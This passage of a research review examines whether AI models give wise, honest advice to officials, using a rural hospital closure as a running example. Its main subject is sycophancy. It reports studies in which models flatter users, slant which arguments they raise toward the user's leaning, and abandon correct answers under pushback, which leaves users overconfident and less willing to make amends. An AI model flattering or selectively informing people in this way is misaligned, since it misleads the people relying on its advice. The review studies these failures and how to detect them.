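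This hedging may be more a matter of habit than of ability. In a smaller test with 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to reply as a forum commenter would, and the gap in hedging shrank by 48%. A minister might get firmer advice by asking for it. But a model that becomes firm on request may do so in doubtful cases too, which would be no improvement. The study also used cheap models rather than the leading ones, so it can't show how the best current models would do.

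Irrelevant details may also affect models' judgements. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Direct tests of wisdom

No good study seems to have scored current models on a test of wisdom as a whole. The closest is Piran's proposal, which defines artificial wisdom as reliably keeping or revising a judgement as circumstances require. In its test, a model gives advice on a case that changes in stages, and only some of the changes are relevant.

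In the hospital case, the model might first advise closure. In the next stage, the minister learns that only one nurse in ten would move, so the model should reconsider. In another stage, the minister merely repeats more insistently that closure is right, so the model should keep its advice. It gets credit for keeping its advice only if that advice was acceptable.

Experts and people with a stake in the decision would set out in advance which responses are acceptable. Raters would then score each reply from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. They would give no credit for cautious words or lists of affected people unless these influenced the recommendation. This deals well with the problem that a model can sound wise without reasoning well.

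So far, though, the study is only a plan. It would be expensive, since the full version would test 24 systems on 256 cases and could require 1.24 million separate ratings. Piran's simulations suggest that the study's ability to detect an effect depends heavily on the number of unrelated model families. A simplified version with 12 families would detect a moderate benefit of the wisdom scores over ordinary measures of ability about 74% of the time.

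Piran does report results from an earlier, simpler set of criteria. Nine evaluators, seven of them doctors, rated advice from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five medical emergencies. The models scored lowest on long-term consequences, averaging 2.7 out of 4. But there were only 71 completed evaluations, and Piran rightly says the results neither validate the new test nor show which model is best.

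### Strong on knowledge, weaker on adjustment

The results suggest that models are better at providing relevant information than at adapting their advice to the particular decision. They know a great deal, can list most of the considerations an expert would, and write answers that experts like. They seem worse at judging when to decline, how firm to be and when a new fact should change their advice. Johnson and colleagues would call these failures of metacognition. On the Berlin criteria, such an adviser might score high on the two kinds of knowledge but too low on context and uncertainty for its answers to count as wise.

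Some users have a similar impression. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom". He mainly means that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's opinion, but it concerns a model that Artificial Analysis ranks second in the world for general ability.

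The pattern could partly reflect which models researchers happened to test. The law professors judged two Google models from 2025, the Reddit study used four cheap ones, and only the factual test covers the latest systems. Gemini 4's low rate of guessing also shows that at least one of these weaknesses isn't common to all leading models. To find out whether models really can be strong on knowledge but weak on adjustment, researchers would have to give the same current models both kinds of test. Until then, a minister has better reason to trust a model's list of things to consider about the hospital than how sure it sounds about closing it.

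## How can honest counsel be told apart from flattery?

The most practical way to tell them apart is to ask for the same advice twice, wording the question to favor the opposite view the second time, and check whether the advice changes to match. A single reply is rarely enough to tell. If a language model agrees with a health minister that a rural hospital should close, it may be flattering the minister, or the minister may be right.

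The hospital decision has no correct answer, so a tester can't detect flattery by seeing a model abandon one, as they could on a factual question. Disagreement doesn't prove independence, because developers could train a model to object to every plan. Its objections would be worth as little as constant praise, since in both cases the verdict depends only on what the minister wants.

Flattery doesn't have to contain anything false. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that human flatterers often exaggerate partial truths or leave out faults. They also note that humans flatter for personal gain, while a model does it because of how developers trained it, and that human flatterers often have an audience. Colleagues may notice that one adviser always agrees with the minister, but usually nobody else sees the minister's chat with a model.

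### Three definitions of sycophancy

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives the narrowest definition, which covers only facts. A model shows factual sycophancy when it endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user seems to support it. Testers often look for this by objecting after the model gives a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive sycophancy" and a switch from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". An adviser should drop a mistake when somebody points it out, so it seems odd to call the second kind sycophancy. But a model that drops a mistake only because the user sounded annoyed has reached the right answer by luck and has not shown honesty.

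*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) uses a broader concept, social sycophancy, which is a model's general affirmation of the user, including the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. It can occur even when the model contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the claim but still gives the reassurance the user hoped for.

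A third definition compares the model's answer with the conclusion it would draw from the evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses probability theory to separate sycophantic shifts from rational responses to new information. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) calls an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's own conclusion is, and exaggerated if it is further away. Suppose the minister expects 60 of the hospital's 100 nurses to move, and the model's best estimate, given that expectation and its own evidence, is 44. Reporting 50 would be sycophantic, and reporting 36 would be exaggerated.

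This definition works best for cases where agreement is deserved. The minister may have talked to the nurses, so a model can reasonably move towards the minister's figure as far as that evidence warrants. But someone has to work out what the model would have concluded, which is feasible for an estimate of nurse numbers but much harder for whether safer surgery outweighs a town's attachment to its hospital.

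### How far do researchers agree?

Researchers agree that sycophancy matters but not on which behaviours count. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. They found that 44 papers cover models that openly defer to the user on verifiable claims. Only 16 cover slanted framing or omission on matters of opinion, which a minister has most reason to worry about.

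They then asked 106 experts, 47 of whom had written one of the papers, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184. Averaging the ratings of all 106 experts raised it to 0.96 by evening out their disagreements.

| Average rating | Open | Subtle |
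|---|---|---|
| Favouring the user's position | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Flattering the user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

On average, the experts considered a slanted choice of arguments as sycophantic as open agreement, but hardly considered a deferential tone sycophantic at all. This emphasis seems right for an adviser to governments, because a minister can tolerate a deferential tone more easily than missing arguments.

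The definition of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues note that the benchmark SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual objections, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, ranked it the least sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues against a single sycophancy score because two models with the same score may need different remedies.

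### Comparison with human verdicts

Where there is no answer key, researchers can compare a model's verdict with the verdicts of people who read the same story. Cheng and colleagues did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. They used three sets of texts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they did
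- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

An LLM judge picked out the replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action and those that explicitly did not. The endorsement rate is:

affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

The models endorsed 51% of the actions that the Reddit community had condemned and 47% of the potentially harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate on the advice requests was 48% above the human rate of 39%. Their headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Both the 48% and the 49% seem to be differences in percentage points, because 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, and because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so a percentage increase from it can't be calculated. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions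 in the advice requests.

The rate counts only replies that take an explicit side, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests. The Reddit figure also treats every disagreement with the community as sycophancy, though the community hears only one side and may judge harshly. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used paid online workers' judgements instead.

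For a government decision, the harder problem is finding people to compare the model with. Thousands of people can judge a rude houseguest, but few have read a ministry's brief on a rural hospital. Many of those who have read one work for the minister, which may bias their judgment.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, do without a human verdict. Readers look at a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which fall into three groups, or facets:

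| Facet | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to win favour |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user |

The researchers began with 30 statements, which 291 people used to rate conversations about stress. A second group of 291 rated conversations with a chatbot instructed either to flatter users or to challenge them, and the researchers used the results to cut the list to eight statements. A third group of 295 used those eight to rate new conversations, and the same three facets fitted the ratings acceptably. Internal consistency was 0.86 in the second study and 0.83 in the third. In the second study, the flattering chatbot averaged 4.09 and the challenging one 2.70. In the third, the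 averages were 3.94 and 2.92.

In a fourth study, three language models rated all 838 conversations in the collection, and their ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. But people in the third study rated the flattering and challenging chatbots similarly on excitement (4.01 and 3.61), while GPT-4 rated them very differently (4.92 and 2.76). GPT-4 may have based its ratings on every statement on one overall judgment of each chatbot.

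A bigger problem for judging advisers is that the scale counts agreement even when it is warranted. A model that supports closing the hospital because the evidence does would score high on the first facet, uncritical agreement. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be appropriate, but their statements can't distinguish appropriate agreement from flattery. The scale is better at detecting fawning, but readers already distrust that. Obsequiousness went with lower trust in the chatbot (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. A chatbot that flatters readers by agreeing with them, without fawning, would therefore not make them suspicious.

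### Reversing the user's leaning

Another approach is to compare a model's own answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a test in which a model judges the same dispute twice, once as told by each side, and counts as sycophantic if it absolves both. Some disputes have no guilty party, but a model that regularly absolves both sides is probably siding with whoever asks.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, apply the idea to advice. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to invest in shares, they wrote two opening messages that differed in which way the user was leaning. They also listed 201 considerations, each favouring one direction, and had an LLM judge record which ones the chatbot raised. If the user's leaning has no influence, each consideration should come up equally often in both versions.

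In live conversations with about 1,500 people, the standard chatbot, running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, raised a consideration about 40% of the time when the consideration supported the user's leaning and about 26% of the time when it opposed that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann report a gap of 28.7 points, twice the difference between these rates, because they add together the changes in the arguments for each direction. On the same measure, the gap was 23.4 points in the chatbot's first replies, which the user's later messages could not have influenced.

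The hospital case shows why the reversal is necessary. Suppose a tester lists ten reasons for closing the hospital and ten against. The tester sends the brief to three models many times, half of the time with "I am inclined to close it" and half with "I am inclined to keep it open". These are invented average counts:

| Adviser | Minister leans towards closing | Minister leans towards keeping it open |
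|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 8 reasons for closing, 3 against | 4 for closing, 7 against |
| Steady adviser | 8 for closing, 3 against | 8 for closing, 3 against |
| Contrarian | 4 for closing, 7 against | 8 for closing, 3 against |

The flatterer and the steady adviser give the same balance of reasons to a minister who leans towards closing, so the first column can't distinguish them. Over both columns, the flatterer raises 15 of the 20 reasons that support the minister's leaning (75%) and 7 of the 20 that oppose it (35%), a gap of 40 points. Conlon and Schwardmann's formula would give 80. The steady adviser's gap is zero, even though this adviser makes a much stronger case for closing. The contrarian's gap is −40, so the test also detects insincere disagreement.

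Zero isn't always the best score, though. A minister who already knows the case for closing may gain most from hearing the case against, so a good adviser might give more reasons against the minister's leaning in both versions. Its recommendation should stay the same unless the leaning is evidence, as it may be when the minister has spent a year working on the issue. The tester should therefore compare the recommendations as well as the reasons.

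Counting also ignores how much weight each consideration gets. A model could give the long drive half a clause and surgical safety three paragraphs. A model that favours closure whatever anyone wants also passes perfectly. It may have a bias of its own, such as the tilt towards a designer's interests that Raskin and Garcia complained of in their letter to Trump, though it isn't flattering the minister.

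### How common is sycophancy?

Conlon and Schwardmann also made the broadest recent measurement, sending their 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed reductions in sycophancy. The companies may have reduced the kinds they measured, but slanted arguments don't seem to have become rarer across the industry.

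Rates on factual questions vary much more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Among newer models, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so neither figure is an error rate.

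A model's first replies may understate how sycophantic it is. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back at some point and 9% in those where the user did not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, a benchmark that measures how quickly a model changes position under sustained pressure. This would be a useful test for an AI that advises ministers, because ministers are often good at arguing.

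### Why would an adviser want to please?

In a 1993 analysis of yes-men, the economist Canice Prendergast described an employer who wants the truth but can't observe it, and so judges an employee's report by comparing it with the employer's own opinion. The employee gains by guessing that opinion and moving the report towards it, even if the employer doesn't like flattery. A rater who marks advice about a hospital closure is in much the same position as this employer.

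Prendergast's theory suggests that an adviser trained on ratings would be most sycophantic when raters can't check the answer and the user has revealed a view. Consistent with this, Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy.

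Stephen Morris's 2001 theory describes an adviser who fears looking biased. Suppose some advisers recommend closing every small hospital to save money. An honest adviser who thinks a particular hospital should close may keep quiet, because the minister might mistake the adviser for one of them and stop listening. If raters mark down answers that look partisan, training could similarly make a model give even-handed answers on contested subjects whatever the evidence. The reversal test would miss this, because the model's answers would be equally bland both times.

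Cheng and Reshidi offer a newer explanation in which nobody rewards agreement. In their theory, a company wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising suggests. Suppose the minister expects 60 nurses to move, but the evidence points to 20. A very reliable model would give its evidence more weight and answer, say, 28, while a weaker one would honestly answer 44. Answers further from the minister's expectation therefore make a model look more reliable, so the company has a reason to make the weaker model exaggerate and answer 36. If users check all answers equally often, some exaggeration remains however often they check.

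The result can change if users mostly check answers that surprise them. Checking exposes the weaker model's larger errors, so it becomes safer to stay near what the minister expects and answer 50. The theory also predicts that sycophancy disappears on topics where the model is nearly as good as advertised and on topics where it has almost no information.

This is a mathematical argument without data, and it assumes the company chooses how its model reports to protect its reputation. But something similar could happen in training if raters look up only the answers that surprise them, since the model would then not be penalized for mistakes that match their expectations. Checking welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones should help, although in Cheng and Reshidi's theory this leaves the minister with an adviser that exaggerates.

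### Would a less flattering model be contrary or cold?

There is good evidence that a model can become less sycophantic by becoming more stubborn. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when the user suggested it with how often they adopted it when it came from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook.

| Model | User suggests the answer | Trustworthy source suggests it |
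|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much harder to sway, even with good evidence. Instructions against deferring to the user similarly made models less willing to follow reliable sources. In the hospital case, such a model might stick to its estimate of 44 nurses after the chief nurse sends in a survey of the whole staff.

The researchers also told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, but the user's mistaken suggestion swayed them about as much as when the user would see the answer. This suggests the models give users' claims too much weight as evidence, and aren't just adjusting their answers to please an audience. A test for sycophancy should therefore also check whether the model changes its mind when it should, as Piran's staged cases would.

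The worry that a less flattering chatbot would seem cold is weaker. In the studies by Rehani and colleagues, readers' ratings of a chatbot's empathy were almost unrelated to obsequiousness (0.09 and −0.06), so a model could probably stop fawning without seeming less caring. Empathy ratings were more closely associated with uncritical agreement (0.34 in both studies). But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone, so developers can at least try to change how much a model agrees without making it less friendly. They may not succeed, since in research cited by Ye and colleagues, training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic.

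### Would a test of wise reasoning catch a flatterer?

A test of wise reasoning would probably detect a crude flatterer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which would lower their scores on such a test.

A more polished flatterer could get good ratings. Cheng and Reshidi give an example in which two people, one hopeful and one sceptical, ask about the evidence on intermittent fasting. The hopeful one reads that the results look promising, and the sceptic reads that the case looks weak. Both replies add that researchers are still studying the long-term effects, so a rater who saw only one reply might credit it with intellectual humility.

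A model could do the same with the hospital. For a minister who wants to close it, the model could describe the surgical record as clear and the danger of the longer drive as uncertain. For a minister who wants to keep it open, it could describe the drive as clearly dangerous and the surgical record as hard to interpret. Both replies could mention the same reasons, consider the townspeople and the surgeons, allow for change and propose a compromise, so even counting the reasons would not tell them apart.

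Raters would have to grade the two replies side by side and compare how firmly each states the same claim. They could then credit humility only where both replies express doubt about the same claims.

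## What does flattering advice do to people's decisions?

Flattering advice leaves people more confident that they are right, and less willing to change course, than critical advice does. But talking to an ordinary chatbot, which is already somewhat flattering, seems to make many choices less one-sided than getting no advice. Making the chatbot more flattering removes most of that benefit. These findings seem to conflict mainly because researchers have compared flattery with different alternatives, such as critical advice or no advice.

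### Quarrels with other people

Besides measuring how often chatbots endorse what users do, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, taken from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the community, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds.

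These are the differences between the average ratings of people who got flattering replies and people who got disapproving ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

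The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people could rely on their own memories. Even so, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation. Participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or admission of fault in 75% of cases after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

The tone of the reply made no clear difference to either judgement, so a chatbot without a warm tone could presumably mislead people just as much. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought a machine had written it, but flattery swayed them about equally either way. Flattery had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

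### Choices about money and policy

The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann covers a much wider range of decisions. Each of the roughly 1,500 participants was given ten of its 30 tasks. In one task, participants estimated a tax bill. In another, they said how far they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. Real money was at stake in 24 of the tasks.

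Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks, they then decided without any chat. In others, before deciding, they talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident about their leaning. This let the researchers check whether talking to a chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings further apart.

The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, even though the arguments it chose favoured the user's leaning. People leaning towards a high number chose a lower one than they would have without the chat, and people leaning towards a low number chose a higher one. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was about one standard deviation, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The more flattering chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable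 from no effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. They had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them more pessimistic. Economists and computer scientists alike made this mistake, and senior researchers made it as often as junior ones.

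The result is fairly robust. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically clear, by a lenient standard, in only ten. By a similar standard, it clearly widened in just one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. But three tasks offered only two options, and in these almost any disturbance makes opposite groups look more alike. Replacing those choices with participants' ratings of how sure they were reduced the overall narrowing to 0.13.

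Two groups can move closer together by settling on a bad answer, so convergence alone doesn't show that people decided better. The best evidence of improvement comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This small gain would put an average participant ahead of about 55% of those who had no chat. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but flattery can also raise confidence.

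### Why the two results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved. If the two groups differ in how sure they are, approval may have made one group surer or criticism may have made the other less sure. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an ordinary chatbot with having no conversation. Their main result is therefore evidence about whether people would do better not to ask a chatbot, while the results of Cheng and colleagues are evidence about whether developers should make chatbots more critical.

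Conlon and Schwardmann varied how flattering the chat was and found an effect in the same direction as Cheng and colleagues did. People with opposite leanings ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more flattering chat than after the ordinary one.

The critical replies may also have caused some of the effect in the quarrels. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattered group did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral group did. This experiment measured somewhat different attitudes, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the results depend a good deal on what flattery is compared with.

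The effect of flattering advice probably also depends on its subject. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work or point out a risk that an investor has missed. In a quarrel, it has only one party's account, so it has less information to offer and its approval may influence that person more. In a decision about closing a hospital, it may have useful information about surgical safety but only the minister's account of the town's objections.

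The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people what they intended to do, and didn't check whether they later apologised. Conlon and Schwardmann had the advantage of observing actual choices, often with money attached, but the sums were small and few participants had much of their self-image invested in the choices. They warn that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved. This may apply to a minister who has publicly promised to close a hospital.

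### Do people correct for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. If a friend praises every meal, you learn to treat "delicious" as "fine". In their mathematical model, an adviser with useful evidence shifts its answer towards what the user already believes, and a user who knows the size of the shift can undo it.

Suppose two ministers are considering the same closure. One expects 60 of the hospital's 100 nurses to move to the larger hospital, and the other expects 20. The adviser's evidence points to 40. Each minister works out what that evidence must be and settles halfway between it and the original guess. These are invented figures:

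| Situation | What the ministers hear | What they conclude | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing | 60 and 20 | 40 |
| Honest adviser | 40 and 40 | 50 and 30 | 20 |
| Adviser shades by 10, as the ministers expect | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 | 20 |
| Adviser shades by 20, but they expect 10 | 60 and 20 | 55 and 25 | 30 |
| Adviser shades by 20, but they expect none | 60 and 20 | 60 and 20 | 40 |

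Flattery does no harm here if the ministers expect it, because they can still work out the figure of 40. Unexpected flattery makes the advice less beneficial. This fits the results for the more flattering chatbot and the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, perhaps because the weekly users had learned what to expect.

But the experiment doesn't show that people discount flattery. If the adviser shades its answers by 10 and the ministers take them at face value, they end up at 55 and 25, still closer together than where they started. About 38% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. Hearing those arguments might have been enough to moderate people's choices, even if they never suspected any bias.

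There is also some evidence that people don't notice flattery. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning debug programs with the help of two chatbots. One tended to confirm the students' misconceptions, and the other tended to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the first, and were less likely to correct their mistaken beliefs. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The sample is small, but people are unlikely to correct for a chatbot's bias if they don't notice it.

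*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes the opposite assumption, that users treat what the model shows them as a fair sample. Suppose the health minister thinks two success rates for hospital closures, 80% and 50%, are equally likely. The model lists five closures that went well. If they were a random sample, each would multiply the odds in favour of the 80% figure by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and all five would make the minister about 91% sure of it. If the model picked them because the minister seemed to favour closure, the examples, though true, are almost no evidence of how often closures succeed.

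The researchers tested this with a classic puzzle, in which 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and an AI then gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but can rule that guess out after seeing 2-8-14.

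Among participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, and the group's confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Among those who saw sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. When the chatbot was told to praise participants but not told which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. So the main problem seems to have been the choice of examples, not the compliments.

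This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. However, everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, and they might have done no better without one, since people who test their own guesses also tend to pick examples that fit them.

Repeated conversations could make the problem worse. UNU's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can be drawn into a false belief. The AI affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too. The risk depends heavily on what the user assumes about the adviser.

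### Opinions on public questions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Flattery also raised people's opinion of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

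Attitudes changed because of the one-sided choice of facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So an adviser that never compliments a minister could still make the minister's views more extreme by leaving out inconvenient facts. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in this research, and that models made explicitly flattering or disagreeable only sometimes changed them.

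A newer experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), had 200 Americans discuss policy questions that a government might face: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be more agreeable.

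Participants changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of discussions, and the figure hardly differed between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-minded chatbot, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Such a drop might help a minister who is too sure that the nurses will move. But the difference in confidence was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and with roughly 50 people talking to each version, they could easily have missed modest effects on opinions.

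They also had 198 people write two emails and revise them using a chatbot's feedback. The emails improved by about the same amount whichever version of the chatbot people used. But these were simple messages about a wrong delivery and a noisy neighbour, so a more critical adviser may have had little to improve.

### Three weeks of flattery

Most of these experiments involve one short conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also includes a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

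People who used the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than those who used the neutral one. But they weren't more certain of their views, didn't differ in intellectual humility, and didn't rate themselves higher relative to the average person. This is mildly reassuring, since three weeks of agreement might have made them more sure of themselves.

Flattery had clearer effects on how people felt about other sources of advice. Compared with the neutral group, users of the flattering chatbot moved 0.37 points on a seven-point scale towards consulting it rather than friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

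In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants feel more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand it. Both effects were small. If something similar happens at work, a minister may be less inclined, after a satisfying conversation with a chatbot, to discuss the closure with the surgeons, who could supply information the chatbot doesn't have.

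### Do people want more flattery?

People often prefer flattery to criticism. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated their quality 9% to 15% higher than that of the disapproving ones. Their ratings of how likely they were to return for similar advice were also about 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users, if anything, slightly disliked extra flattery. These results fit together once it is clear what people were choosing between:

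| Source | Flattering chatbot compared with | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving one | The flattering one |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral and challenging ones | 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering one |
| Naveed and Fain | An accuracy-minded one | The flattering one, on respect and satisfaction |
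| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary one | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary one | The ordinary one, by a little |

People seem to like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already give them. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to use the same chatbot again, telling them that their answer might count. Extra flattery lowered the share who said yes by 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that companies have little commercial reason to make their models more flattering, but may lose users if they make them much less flattering.

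It is less clear what people like about flattering advice. Participants who chose the flattering chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Naveed and Fain varied both how much their chatbots agreed and the chatbots' manner, so they can't tell whether users disliked the accuracy-focused chatbot's opinions or its manner. If it was the manner, developers might be able to make candid advice more welcome without weakening it.

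Users also react badly to flattery they can recognise. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people. When a chatbot adapted its position to match the user's, people trusted it less if it also paid compliments, but more if its tone was neutral. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, users also lost trust in a chatbot that agreed with factual errors. These reactions would do little to protect a minister whose adviser agrees with them in a neutral tone on a question with no correct answer.

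### Warning labels

Flattery from a chatbot may sway people because they don't know about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether telling them helps. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

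The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly reduced how much people trusted the chatbot, how objective they found it and how inclined they felt to use it again. But they did not clearly make people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

| Change compared with no label, in standard deviations | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
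|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The true reduction in how strongly people felt they were in the right could plausibly be as large as 0.20 standard deviations. Flattery's effect on real disputes in the earlier experiment was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the spread of its results, so even a reduction of 0.20 would undo only about a third of it.

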